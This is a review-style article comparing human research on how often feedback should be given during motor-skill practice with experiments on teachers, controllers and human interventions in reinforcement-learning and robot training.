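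Another experiment favoured constant feedback. Fujii, Lulic and Chen (2016), in *More Feedback Is Better than Less*, taught 20 people an unfamiliar way of reaching for a target, similar to a hook punch in boxing. The participants wore eye masks and heard a tone that became louder as their elbow and shoulder angles moved away from the correct pattern. Ten people heard the tone on all 100 practice trials and ten on every second trial. The groups made errors of similar size during practice, but the group with constant feedback made significantly smaller errors on tests without the tone, both immediately afterwards and the next day. Fujii and colleagues had predicted the opposite. But with only ten people in each group, this result is no more secure than those of the small experiments that support the hypothesis.

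In an earlier experiment (*Frequent feedback enhances complex motor skill learning*), Wulf, Shea and Matschiner (1998) had 27 people practise slalom movements on a ski simulator for two days. The feedback was about when they began to apply force in each movement, because experts do this relatively late. On the third day, nobody received feedback. People who had received it on every trial began to apply force later than a control group that had never received any, and those who had received it on half of the trials were in between. More feedback seems to have helped, but the clear difference was between constant feedback and none, so the result is weaker evidence that feedback on every trial is better than feedback on half of them.

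The last three experiments gave feedback during the movement and about the movement itself, whereas the original hypothesis concerned KR after a trial. This difference can't explain the conflict, because the balance experiment also used such feedback but had the opposite result.

### When might frequent feedback do harm?

Researchers have proposed several conditions that could explain why the results vary so much. McKay and colleagues found no significant effect of any condition they tested. The proposals are more unconfirmed than refuted, because a collection of small experiments can easily miss differences between conditions.

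**Task complexity.** Fujii and colleagues cite a 2004 review by Wulf and Shea, who noticed that studies supporting the guidance hypothesis tended to use simple laboratory tasks, while studies contradicting it tended to use more complex ones. Marschall and colleagues suggest a possible reason. In most of the experiments they examined, people seemed to reach their final level within the first block or two of practice. Further feedback would then mainly encourage them to correct random variation, whereas people learning a complex skill would still have real errors to correct.

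McKay objects that if frequent feedback does harm by leading people to neglect their own senses, it is not obvious why task difficulty should matter. The objection is weaker if the harm comes from overcorrection.

Another difference between laboratory tasks and sports is that a person who throws or kicks a ball can usually see where it lands, which might protect athletes from dependence on a coach. But constant feedback also did not harm the golfers behind the curtain or the people in eye masks, who could not see their results.

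**Skill level.** Wulf and colleagues limited their claim about the ski simulator to learners who had not yet reached a certain level of expertise. That would fit with fading feedback as skill grows. But their participants practised for only two days, so the experiment could not show whether constant feedback becomes harmful later. *The effect of augmented feedback on the performance and learning*, a review of research on adults, describes current understanding of how expertise, task complexity and feedback frequency interact as limited.

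**Age.** The evidence is mixed on whether children and older adults need more feedback than the university students in many of the early experiments. *How can instructions and feedback with external focus be shaped*, a review of research on children, found four relevant retention studies of typically developing children. Reduced feedback was better in two, and the other two found no significant difference. Children with cerebral palsy retained more with reduced feedback in one study, while autistic children did better with constant feedback in another. Marco-Ahulló and colleagues describe an experiment in which older adults learned a balance task better with either 50% feedback or none than with 100%, although everyone received some additional feedback after each trial. Fujii and colleagues found no significant relationship between age and retention, but they had only 20 participants.

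**Direction of attention.** Feedback can direct learners' attention to their own bodies or to the effects of their movements. Wulf, Chiviacowsky and colleagues (2010), in *Frequent External-Focus Feedback Enhances Motor Learning*, suspected that frequent feedback does harm only when it makes people think about their bodies. They taught a soccer throw-in to 48 children aged 10 to 12. One group received feedback about their bodies, such as that the back should be arched at the start of the throw. The other group received the same advice in terms of the movement's effect, such as an instruction to make a "C". Half of each group received feedback after every throw, and the other half after every third throw.

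Two judges then rated the children's technique without knowing which group each child was in. Children who had received comments about the movement's effects after every throw did best on tests given without comments and at a shorter distance than in practice. Among children who had received comments about their bodies, the frequency of comments made no difference.

The first result supports the proposal that frequent comments can help when they direct attention outwards. The second goes against the other half of the proposal. It also fails to replicate Weeks and Kordus (1998), who used the same task, age group and body-related comments and found better technique with comments after every third throw. All the children in the 2010 experiment could see where the ball landed and heard their accuracy score after every throw, so the experiment tested how often to comment on technique, not how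 often to give KR.

**Rhythm or overall duration.** A movement's relative timing, or rhythm, is the share of the total time that each part takes. It stays the same when a person performs the whole movement faster or slower. In *Reducing Knowledge of Results about Relative versus Absolute Timing*, Wulf, Lee and Schmidt (1994) gave separate feedback on rhythm and total duration. Participants practised three movement patterns with the same rhythm but different total durations, and received each kind of feedback on either 100% or 50% of trials.

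People who received less feedback about rhythm learned the rhythm better. Less feedback about duration made no difference when people repeated the practised movements, but people who had received constant feedback were more accurate when they had to produce a new movement.

The analysis by Marschall and colleagues also suggests this, since the reversal appeared only in tasks that involved learning a movement's structure, although their abstract names the other kind of task. But this distinction would exclude some of the hypothesis's best early evidence. In the army experiment on summaries, for example, the students only had to match a total duration.

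## What would the same trade-off look like in a learning algorithm?

Testing an agent for the guidance effect requires a new definition of retention, because a trained agent does not forget the way a person does. Its policy is usually a neural network, which uses many stored numbers, called weights, to turn a description of the situation into an action. Only training changes the weights, so without further training the policy stays the same however much time passes.

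A delayed test on people also combines the effects of removing the feedback, of people adjusting their movements by feel during the test, and of two days of other activity since practice. A researcher can study these effects separately in an agent, where "retention" could mean that the agent performs well once the trainer stops, that it keeps its skill if it goes on learning without the trainer, or that the skill survives training on something else.

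### A test for each meaning

To measure how an agent performs without its trainer, a researcher freezes the agent's weights and runs it with and without the trainer's help. *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison with simulated walking robots. During training, a separate recovery controller took over whenever a robot strayed too far from upright, and gave control back once the robot was steady. By the end of training, switching the controller off made no measurable difference for two of the three robots. The third, the four-legged Go1, averaged 5,384 points with the controller and 4,800 without it, a loss of about 11%. Go1 still needed the controller on about 5% of its steps, while the other two had stopped triggering it.

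Daneshmand and colleagues also proved a limit on this loss. Let J(help) and J(alone) be the expected returns with and without the controller, r the largest possible reward on one step, and β the share of time that the agent alone would spend outside the safe region, with later steps counting for less. Then

|J(alone) − J(help)| ≤ 2rβ / (1 − γ)²

The limit is too loose to predict real scores. When γ is 0.99, it rules nothing out once β reaches 1%. But it shows where the dependence comes from, since an agent that never leaves the safe region by itself loses nothing when the controller is removed.

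A loss of this kind is not yet a guidance effect. That requires a comparison between agents trained with different amounts of help, in which the order reverses:

J(help) is higher after frequent help, but J(alone) is lower.

Go1 relied on its controller but had still benefited from it. In a related set of runs, Go1 agents trained by this method averaged 4,821 points without the controller, compared with 3,555 for agents that never had one.

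The test for continued learning starts when the trainer stops but the algorithm keeps updating the weights. At intervals, the researcher tests how well a frozen copy of the agent performs without help and records how far its performance has fallen since the trainer stopped. The result will depend heavily on how the program handles missing judgements. If the program skips those updates, the agent doesn't change and passes automatically. If the program records a zero, the agent may unlearn good behaviour that the trainer would have praised. If a reward model takes over the scoring, the agent's stability depends on how accurate that model is.

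To test whether a skill survives later training, a researcher can train some agents on a task with frequent feedback and others with infrequent feedback, train them all on a second task for the same number of updates, and then test them on the first. A decline on the first task is what researchers usually mean by forgetting in language models. The agents should be equally good at the first task before the second begins, because a more skilled agent has more skill to lose. The researcher also needs to score the agents while they are receiving feedback, to tell whether frequent feedback gave them the advantage that the guidance hypothesis describes.

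### Help that hides the agent's mistakes

Physical guidance, which produced the strongest dependence in people, keeps a learner's movements close to the target. Help can similarly keep an agent out of states that it will have to deal with alone.

Suppose an agent errs on 20% of its steps and a teacher undoes each error with probability L. Of the 200 errors in 1,000 steps, 200 × (1 − L) remain uncorrected. Only these errors let the agent experience the consequences and practise recovering.

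| Probability that the teacher undoes an error (L) | Uncorrected errors in 1,000 steps | Two uncorrected errors in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 0.4 |
| 0.99 | 2 | 0.004 |

The last column shows that serious trouble disappears much faster than single errors. At L = 0.99, the agent would make two uncorrected errors in a row about once in 250,000 steps. If it still erred on 20% of its steps when tested alone, it would make two errors in a row about once in 25 steps.

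The example assumes that the error rate is the same in every state and does not fall with practice, that errors are independent, and that the teacher undoes only real errors. The 1,000 actions also include those the teacher undoes. If they included only actions that stand, there would be 200, 111 and 2.5 uncorrected errors at L = 0, 0.5 and 0.99, which is much the same pattern. The assumption of equal error rates is the least realistic, because an agent probably errs more often in unfamiliar states. This would make the missing practice more harmful.

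Harnack and colleagues suggest that this mechanism may explain why very frequent correction sometimes slowed their robot arms' learning early in training. Their teacher made the training task easier, so the arms seldom encountered poor combinations of state and action, yet the test was equivalent to L = 0. The teacher's judgments also did not enter the reward or change the policy directly, so the arm learned little from a mistake the teacher undid. They offer this explanation mainly for teachers that correct mistakes.

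Whether help hides mistakes or teaches recovery depends partly on what the algorithm learns from it. Daneshmand and colleagues also trained a robot called Ant, whose recovery controller was unreliable. When tested without the controller, agents averaged 433 points if their policies had not been trained to copy it, and 3,124 if the algorithm had also trained them to copy its actions from successful recoveries.

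### What imitation learning adds

Imitation learning provides a mathematical version of the same problem. In its simplest form, an expert performs the task and the agent learns to copy the expert's action in each state. The expert controls every step, so the agent sees only the states that the expert reaches.

Suppose that the trained agent picks a wrong action with probability e in those states, that an attempt lasts T steps, and that each step costs between 0 and 1. A mistake may take the agent somewhere the expert never went, where its training is no guide. In the worst case, every remaining step then goes wrong. A mistake on the first step costs T, a mistake on the second costs T − 1, and so on, so the expected extra cost is at most about

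e × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = eT(T + 1)/2

which grows with the square of T. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the general limit as eT² and point out that on some problems the cost really does grow this way. If e = 0.001 and T = 100, the limit is 10.

They also prove a better limit for an agent whose error rate is e in the states it reaches itself. Its extra cost is at most ueT, where u is the most one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With u = 1 and the same e and T, the limit is 0.1, a hundredth of the previous limit.

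This comparison depends on the expert being able to recover from a wrong action within a few steps. If one mistake can ruin the whole attempt, u may be as large as T, which would remove the advantage. The agent must also achieve the same low error rate in its own states, which may be harder because they include the consequences of its mistakes. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, cautions that such limits don't guarantee good performance from a finite amount of data.

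Ross and colleagues proposed an algorithm called DAgger, which trains an agent on the states it reaches itself. The expert first demonstrates the task. The agent then acts, and the expert labels each state it reached with the right action. The program adds these labels to the earlier data and retrains the policy, and the cycle repeats many times. The expert may share control in early rounds, when a novice would wander into states that don't matter later, but the expert's share must fall towards zero on average. Ross and colleagues found that giving the agent full control after the first round often worked best.

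DAgger therefore gradually reduces the expert's control, but the expert still judges every step in every round. If the analogy with human practice depended on the relative frequency of feedback, this schedule should produce a dependent agent, yet the theory supports it. The risk of dependence comes from letting the teacher determine which states the agent visits.

Both limits take the error rate as given, and later work has changed the comparison between them. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) studied how the extra cost depends on the number of demonstrations, n. The standard analysis of training only on the expert's states gave a cost proportional to T²/n, but they proved that T/n is possible with log loss, a penalty that grows as the agent gives the expert's action a lower probability. Their result requires an expert that always acts the same way in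 the same state, a policy that the agent's network can represent, and a network that uses the same weights at every step. Under these conditions, querying the expert about the agent's own states does not improve the result further unless the problem has additional structure.

For robots, whose actions are continuous quantities such as forces, errors can grow faster than T². *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that they can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a stable system. But *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that one round of demonstrations can prevent this if a program adds random noise to the expert's actions in some of the demonstrations. The noise pushes the expert slightly off course, so the demonstrations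 include recoveries. This works only if the expert can recover from small disturbances.

If an agent lacks practice near its mistakes because a teacher helped too much, the teacher can help less, demonstrate recoveries, or label the agent's mistakes without preventing them.

### Judging success without the trainer

People who receive constant feedback may never learn to judge their own movements. An agent's counterpart to this judgment is a learned estimate of success, such as a reward model or a prediction of the return from the current state.

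An agent with a frozen policy often doesn't need such an estimate. A person in a no-feedback test changes the next movement if the last one felt wrong, but an agent with fixed weights applies the same policy throughout. It would perform worse without an estimate only if it used one while acting, for example to choose among possible actions or decide whether to try again. The estimate matters more when the agent keeps learning, because something must then replace the trainer's judgements.

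Frequent feedback would not obviously prevent an agent from acquiring this estimate. A person may neglect to judge a movement when the result is about to arrive, but a program's designer decides whether it includes a reward model. Every human judgement gives that model another training example, so more feedback should normally make it more accurate. The exception is feedback on a narrow range of behaviour. A reward model trained only on nearly perfect attempts may score clumsy ones inaccurately, and a teacher who undoes most mistakes would leave few clumsy attempts to train on.

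Dependence can arise more directly if the trainer's signal is an input to the policy. Suppose a robot must choose the correct one of two doors and could learn to read their markings well enough to be right 90% of the time. If a trainer always lights up the correct door, following the light never fails, so the algorithm has no need to use the markings. If the trainer uses the light on only half of the trials, the robot has to learn the markings for the rest.

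| | Correct during training | Correct without the light |
|---|---|---|
| Light on every trial | 100% | 50% |
| Light on half of the trials | 95% | 90% |

This invented case shows the complete reversal that the guidance hypothesis predicts. It assumes the robot with constant help learns nothing about the markings, and that both robots find out afterwards whether they chose correctly. If the trainer's signal were only a training label and never an input, lighting every door would leave no such gap.

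### Chasing noisy judgements

Learning algorithms can overcorrect in much the same way. Most of them change the policy slightly after each judgement or group of judgements, and a setting called the learning rate determines the size of the change. A high rate makes the agent respond strongly to errors in the trainer's judgement or to random variation in its own performance.

In the earlier example of a timed movement with a random spread of 20 milliseconds, the learner corrected the whole of every miss. If a learner instead corrects a fraction a of each miss, the long-run spread is

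20 × √(2 / (2 − a))

With a = 1 this is 28.3 milliseconds, and with a = 0.1 it is 20.5. An agent that receives feedback after every attempt can therefore avoid nearly all the overcorrection if its designer lowers the learning rate. The designer could also average several judgements before each update, which resembles summary feedback without discarding any information.

The lower rate slows learning at the beginning. An agent with a large initial error removes it in one step if a = 1, but needs 22 steps to reduce it to a tenth if a = 0.1. Designers therefore often start with a high learning rate and reduce it during training, which limits late overcorrection without reducing the number of judgements.

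When training stops, a frozen policy keeps the offset from its last correction. In this example, the offset has a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds with full corrections and 4.6 milliseconds with corrections of a tenth. The agent that makes full corrections therefore does worse once feedback stops, but it was already doing worse during training after the first few attempts. Overcorrection can make frequent feedback harmful, but it doesn't easily explain why frequent feedback would help during training and hurt afterwards.

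### Feedback that only labels behaviour

In many systems, the trainer watches recordings and labels or compares them. These judgements change the weights later, but they do not undo an action, hand control to someone else or give the policy a hint while it acts. If the weights are frozen, the agent performs the same whether or not a trainer is watching, so the difference between J(help) and J(alone) is zero by definition.

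Frequent labels may produce a worse policy than infrequent ones if, for example, the trainer becomes tired or rewards the wrong behaviour. The cause would be bad instruction rather than dependence, and the damage should be visible before the trainer leaves. Some explanations of the trade-off in humans, such as changes to a memory during sleep, have no direct counterpart in an ordinary network with fixed weights.

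Not all agents have to work alone, either. Daneshmand and colleagues treat their recovery controller as a permanent safeguard, so Go1's reliance on it would be a problem only if the controller failed or someone removed it. Soldiers firing through smoke, by contrast, cannot keep the feedback they had in training.

### Intermittent reward in animals

Animals rewarded for only some of their responses usually keep responding longer after the rewards stop than animals rewarded every time. Psychologists call this the partial reinforcement extinction effect and have studied it since the 1940s. *Avian Emotions* describes it as occurring in many species and across a wide range of conditions. At first sight it resembles the guidance effect, and Schmidt and Shapiro noted the similarity after their experiment with feedback on every third trial.

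The usual explanations, however, concern how an animal reacts to missing rewards. *Affective–associative two-process theory* describes one account, in which an animal used to occasional rewards needs more unrewarded responses to notice a change. *Avian Emotions* describes another, in which partly rewarded animals have already learned to respond just after an unrewarded trial, so the end of rewards disrupts them less. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* also mentions frustration theory, in which these animals learn to keep responding while they anticipate frustration.

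The effect may partly depend on the number of rewards per second of signal. Rewarding every 24-second signal gives the same rate as rewarding half of all 12-second signals. *Probability and Rate of Reinforcement in Negative Prediction Error Learning* reports that the effect was absent in mice when the researchers controlled the reward rate.

The tests also measure different things. In a no-feedback test, the person's target stays the same, and a good score requires accuracy. In the animal experiments, the response is no longer rewarded, and the score is how long the animal continues. A pigeon that keeps pecking a key after the rewards stop has not become better at pecking. The two effects are therefore probably different, although both concern learners who have practiced without an outside signal.

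For agents, the comparable test is one in which the agent keeps learning after feedback stops and its program treats missing feedback as a reward of zero. A simple algorithm does not reproduce the animal effect in this test. Suppose an agent estimates the reward for an action and, after each try, moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards the reward it received. The estimate settles near 1 if the reward was always 1, and stays around 0.5 if that reward came half of the time. If the agent gives up when its estimate falls below 0.1, it will continue for about 22 tries after constant reward ends and about 16 after intermittent reward ends. Animals usually do the opposite and continue longer after intermittent reward.

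The result changes if the agent can recognise that it is in a new situation. *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear* (Gershman, Jones and colleagues, 2013) cites work by Redish and colleagues on an agent that used the time since its last reward to tell situations apart. That agent persisted longer after intermittent reward, because the end of rewards looked less like a change.

Gershman and colleagues also tested whether the way shocks are withdrawn affects an old memory. They taught rats to fear a tone that came with a shock, then played the tone 24 more times. One group received no more shocks. The other two each received five, one at growing intervals and the other at shrinking intervals. A month later, the rats whose shocks had become rarer froze for 22% of the tone, compared with 28% for those whose shocks had stopped at once and 34% for those whose shocks had become more frequent.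 Comparing the first and last of these figures helps show the effect of fading, because both groups had received the same number of shocks.

Gershman and colleagues suggest that an abrupt stop leads an animal to form a new memory beside the old one, while a gradual change weakens the old memory. If an agent learned the same way, gradually reducing its rewards to zero while it continued to update could erase a skill more thoroughly than stopping them at once. Gradually reducing a teacher's control over the agent's actions would not carry this risk if the agent still received its ordinary reward for the task.

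## What happens when a simulated teacher corrects an agent more or less often?

The effect depends on the task and on how long the agent has trained. The most direct evidence comes from Harnack and colleagues, who corrected simulated robot arms at eleven different rates and tested them all without the teacher. Near-constant correction gave one arm its best final results but made another's worse. A third arm, also corrected almost constantly, missed nearly every target early in training, when uncorrected arms were hitting most of theirs, but it later caught up.

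### The reaching experiment

Harnack and colleagues simulated the arms of two robots, a small humanoid called NAO and a larger industrial arm made by KUKA. The agent had to move the arm's hand to a target within its reach. NAO used two or four joints, and KUKA used two, four or seven. At each step the agent chose how far to turn every joint, up to 18 degrees. NAO's hand had to come within 17.5 millimetres of the target, and KUKA's within 150 millimetres. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the target and 0 for every other action.

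Each agent had two neural networks. One computed a move from the current joint angles and the target's position, and the other predicted how much reward would follow. The program added a small random variation to each move. If the outcome was better than predicted, the program adjusted the first network to produce a move closer to the varied one.

The simulated teacher's only rule was that moving the hand further from the target was a mistake. After each move, the agent consulted the teacher with a fixed probability, L. If the teacher judged the move a mistake, the agent undid it and tried another. Harnack and colleagues tested values of L from 0 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, as well as 0.99. They avoided L = 1 because an arm must sometimes move away from a target to reach it, and a teacher that blocked every such move could trap the arm.

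The researchers trained 20 agents for each arm and each value of L, each with different random starting weights. At intervals they measured the failure rate, the share of new targets an agent missed when working alone. To compare learning speeds, they noted how many steps the fastest group needed to reach a given failure rate, such as 10%, then compared every group's best result up to that step.

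Harnack and colleagues tried 100 combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, on agents without a teacher, then used the best combination for every value of L. Their results therefore show what a teacher adds to agents already tuned for learning without one. Agents that were corrected often might have done better with settings tuned for frequent correction.

### Results for three of the arms

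For the two-joint NAO arm, more correction was better. All groups improved at a similar pace at first, but the groups with little correction got worse after about 10,000 steps. The groups with L = 0.7 or more eventually hit every target without the teacher, so frequent help had not made them dependent on it.

The four-joint NAO arm learned faster with frequent correction but ended worse at the highest correction rates. Groups with L up to 0.7 converged on similar failure rates, while groups with higher L reached their best results sooner and then slowly deteriorated. In the two-joint arm, the agents with little correction declined, so the decline is not specific to frequent correction.

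The seven-joint KUKA arm gave the most striking result. When the fastest group reached a failure rate of 10%, the failure rate of agents corrected almost constantly (L = 0.99) was about 81 percentage points higher than that of agents with no teacher. No group could have been much below 10% by then, so the agents with L = 0.99 must have missed at least about 91% of the targets, and those with no teacher no more than about 19%. Yet with further training, the best score at L = 0.99 was slightly better than the best score without a teacher.

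No single rate was best throughout. Even for the two-joint NAO arm, the leading value of L changed as training went on.

### Why near-constant correction slowed learning

Harnack and colleagues attribute the slow start to the teacher's help, which hides mistakes, as in the earlier example of a teacher that undoes errors. The second network may add to the problem, because it learns to predict the reward the arm earns with the teacher's help, which is a poor guide to what the arm can achieve alone.

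A seven-joint arm can go wrong in many more ways than a two-joint arm, and it encounters few of them when protected. The two-joint arm has a much smaller range of positions to learn about, which may be why protection did not harm it.

Harnack and colleagues also related the best correction rate early in training to a measure of task complexity. The best early rates were between about 0.78 and 0.95. At 0.78, 22% of mistakes go uncorrected, compared with 5% at 0.95 and 1% at 0.99. An arm at 0.99 therefore gets a fifth as much experience of its own mistakes as an arm at 0.95, which may explain why 0.99 can be so much worse than a slightly lower rate.

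Their suggested schedule raises the rate of correction over time, which is the opposite of fading in people. The agent first makes some mistakes and learns from them, and frequent correction later helps it refine a policy that already works. The agents described above all trained at a fixed rate, so their results may be a reason to try such a schedule but are not a test of it. The results from the four-joint NAO arm also count against a general rule, because the highest correction rates hurt its performance late in training.

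The study tests only half of the guidance effect, because it reports no scores with the teacher present. The early result for the seven-joint arm would be a complete guidance effect if the agents at L = 0.99 had also reached more targets than uncorrected agents while the teacher was helping. They probably did, since the teacher blocked nearly all their mistakes. But their early disadvantage disappeared with more training at the same rate of correction, so the time at which the teacher left would have determined whether the arm seemed dependent or well taught.

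### Earlier studies that disagree

Harnack and colleagues designed their experiment to explain why earlier findings conflicted. Stahlhut, Navarro-Guerrero and colleagues (2016) had found in *Interaction in reinforcement learning reduces the need for finely tuned hyperparameters* that more correction was generally better. They used the same kind of teacher with simpler arms of one, two and three joints, and also tested the agents with the teacher switched off.

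The teacher made little difference to the one-joint arm. For the other two arms, Stahlhut and colleagues compared agents under 22 randomly chosen combinations of settings, and the corrected agents learned faster in all 22. Their advantage was large when the settings were poor and very small when they were good.

Stahlhut and colleagues then varied L. The two-joint arm learned faster at L = 0.1, and most of the gain had come by L = 0.3. The three-joint arm needed more correction and behaved erratically at all but the highest rate. But for this comparison they had picked the settings with the largest gap between corrected and uncorrected agents. The result shows how much a teacher can help a badly tuned agent, and it overstates what a typical agent would gain. Harnack and colleagues began with well-tuned agents, which had less to gain from a teacher, so tuning, as well as complexity, may explain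 some of the disagreement.

Millán-Arias, Fernandes and colleagues (2020), in *A Robust Approach for Continuous Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to balance a pole on a moving cart while conditions changed. According to Harnack and colleagues, they found that too much feedback could delay the start of learning, although agents given a lot of feedback reached their final level at the same time as the others. They concluded that an intermediate frequency was best, and speculated that very frequent right-or-wrong advice could slow learning even if it was always correct.

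*An Evaluation Methodology for Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Simulated Users* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2021) proposed simulated teachers whose accuracy and availability a researcher can set separately. Experiments with real people are hard to repeat because people differ in both, get tired, and learn the task themselves. Harnack and colleagues cite this work as concluding that the gains from very frequent feedback do not justify giving it. Bignold and colleagues describe simulated teachers as suitable for early indications but not as a replacement for people.

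These conclusions are less contradictory than they seem. Frequent correction could speed up a badly tuned agent, delay a well-tuned one, leave both at the same final level and still not be worthwhile. Harnack and colleagues reproduced several of the conflicting patterns in their own experiments, at different levels of complexity.

They also criticise much of the earlier work for reporting only the total reward or the length of attempts, usually without statistical analysis. Totals collected during training also reflect the teacher's help.

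The disagreement about schedules is harder to resolve. Stahlhut and colleagues expected correction to matter most at the beginning, when the agent knows little, and less as the agent improves. They left this schedule of gradually reduced correction, called fading, for later study. Harnack and colleagues' results for the seven-joint arm suggest that the beginning can be the worst time for near-constant correction.

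### Labels that leave mistakes in place

A teacher can also judge an action without undoing it, so the agent still experiences the consequences of its mistakes. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013) studied this in *Policy Shaping* using Advise, the algorithm that keeps a tally of "right" and "wrong" labels for each action in each state. They varied L, the probability that the teacher labelled an action, and C, the probability that a label was correct, which they called consistency.

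If Δ is the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" labels for an action, Advise estimates the probability that the action is the best one as

C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

With C = 0.8, this is 80% when Δ = 1, 94% when Δ = 2 and 98% when Δ = 3, so further labels for the same action soon add very little. Inaccurate labels carry little information, even when they are very frequent. With C = 0.55, the agent needs a lead of 14 "right" labels to reach 94%. Each label adds only 0.1 to the lead on average, compared with 0.6 at C = 0.8. The agent would therefore need roughly 140 labels instead of three or four.

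Advise then multiplies these probabilities by the ones the agent has learned from its own rewards. The result depends mostly on the labels where the agent has little experience, and on that experience where there are few labels.

Griffith and colleagues tested the algorithm on small versions of two video games. In Pac-Man, the agent collected food on a 5 × 5 grid while avoiding a ghost, and in Frogger it crossed a road on a 4 × 4 grid. The scores below measure the reward collected over 300 attempts, where 0 matches an agent with no teacher and 1 is the highest possible score.

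| Teacher | L | C | Pac-Man | Frogger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels every action, always correctly | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| Labels a tenth of actions, always correctly | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Labels half of actions, 80% correctly | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| Labels every action, 55% correctly | 1.0 | 0.55 | −0.01 | 0.02 |

(A table in the paper has the values of L and C for the second and fourth teachers the wrong way round. The paper's text and learning curves give the order used here.)

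When the labels were always correct, labelling every action worked much better than labelling a tenth of them, and there was no sign that frequent feedback did harm. Accuracy mattered even more than frequency, as a teacher that seldom answered but was always right worked better than one that always answered but was right only 55% of the time.

Frequent labels did do harm under another algorithm, Control Sharing, which sometimes lets the labels alone choose the action. In Pac-Man, with every action labelled at 55% accuracy, the agent scored −2.87, far below an agent with no teacher. With the settings used, a single label gave the teacher control, and the agent regained it gradually over about 1,000 steps without a label. The labels' influence depended on how recently they had arrived, not on their accuracy, so a teacher that labelled every action kept control however inaccurate its labels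 were.

Griffith and colleagues did not run a separate test after the teacher stopped. This matters less than it would with a teacher that undoes mistakes, because the agent keeps the tally in memory after the teacher leaves.

Advise needs an estimate of its teacher's reliability. *Policy Shaping* uses a fixed estimate, and setting it to 0.55 for a teacher who was right 80% of the time removed most of the benefit. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (2021) describes a version that estimates each teacher's consistency during training, and tests it with labels on only 20% of actions. With this version, a teacher who is always wrong is as useful as one who is always right, because the agent can reverse every label. Agents that used a fixed consistency of 0.8 did much worse when that value was wrong.

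### Spending a limited amount of advice

In all these experiments, a higher frequency also meant more feedback in total. Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, held the total constant and varied when the agent received it. Their teacher was a trained agent that told a new agent, the student, which action to take. In a full-sized Pac-Man maze, the teacher could give advice 1,000 times over the student's 1,000 training attempts, and one well-played attempt took about 2,000 steps. In Mountain Car, where a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, the limit was 100.

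Torrey and Taylor compared four ways of spending this budget:

- Early advising uses all the advice in the first states the student meets.
- Importance advising saves it for states in which the choice of action matters.
- Mistake correcting also requires the student to announce its action, and gives advice only if the action is wrong.
- Predictive advising replaces the announcement with the teacher's guess about what the student will do.

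The teacher measured the importance of a state as the expected total reward after the best action minus the expected total reward after the worst. Importance is close to zero in an empty corridor of the maze, where the two totals are nearly equal, and high when a wrong turn would lead into a ghost.

The student paused training at regular intervals to play at least 30 test attempts without advice, learning or random exploration. Mistake correcting did best overall. It produced faster learning than importance advising in Pac-Man, and predictive advising came close to mistake correcting when the teacher could guess the student's actions well. Importance advising was usually somewhat better than early advising, though the two were sometimes indistinguishable.

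The comparison is a little unfair to early advising, which has no settings to adjust. In the other three methods, the teacher advises only when a state's importance reaches a threshold, and Torrey and Taylor tried ten thresholds for each pair of teacher and student and reported the best.

The best timing depended on the student. Pac-Man students with a simple description of the game, which limited how well they could ever play, gained most when the teacher gave nearly all its advice in the first 10 attempts. Students with a better description had more to learn. They got no significant benefit from early advising and did best when the teacher spread the same amount of advice over 20 to 100 attempts. A teacher with the simpler description had to advise a student with the better one quickly, before the student overtook it.

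Torrey and Taylor warned that too much advice could hinder a student that differed greatly from its teacher. None of their teachers did harm, but their advice budgets were too small to test the warning. The experiments do show that advice can help without creating dependence. In Pac-Man, even the slowest of these schedules used up its advice within the first tenth of training, and the students did most of their learning after that.

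Later researchers have tried to replace the fixed rules. In *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017), the teacher learns how to use its advice budget, on the assumption that the student always follows advice. *Ask-AC* (2022) instead has the student ask for advice only when it needs it. A second component looks back for states where the student's reward predictions have become unreliable and prompts it to ask there too. Advice can then become more frequent again if the environment changes, which a fixed schedule would not allow.

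### Interventions in robot training

Researchers who train robots now often have a person watch and take control when necessary. The usual measure of frequency is the intervention rate, which *UniIntervene* (2026) defines as the fraction of the robot's steps that are under human control. An intervention gives the robot more information than an undo does, because the person also demonstrates a different action. The algorithm can copy that action as well as learn from its result.

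The teacher's action may not be a good one, though. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people familiar with remote control of robots supervised a simulated robot on three tasks. They tended to step in when its progress stalled. Their action was better than the robot's in 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, measured by the expected reward after each action. A robot that copied every correction would therefore often copy a worse action than its own.

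Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, adjust how closely the robot copies people according to how consistent people are. If σ(s) is the spread of human actions in state s, their algorithm tries to satisfy

|robot's action − average human action| ≤ κσ(s)

where κ is a constant. People pick up an object in much the same way each time, so σ is small and the robot has to stay close to their example. During a precise manoeuvre they vary more, which leaves the robot free to find something better through its own rewards.

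On real robots, this method reached a 90% success rate in at most half the time needed by HIL-SERL, a leading method that also learns from human interventions. Zhao and colleagues also report that the timing of interventions strongly affects training. Their operators help fully at first and then let the robot explore, because in some states exploring alone works better than frequent guidance.

*One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) automates the withdrawal of corrections. Its program uses a recorded demonstration to intervene. Once the robot succeeds in an attempt with fewer than 10 interventions, the program stops intervening in all later attempts. It does so because, according to the paper, constant intervention may reduce exploration and tie the robot to an imperfect demonstration. The rule applies only in experiments where the robot always starts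 from the same position. One success is better evidence that the robot can manage alone when the starting position doesn't vary.

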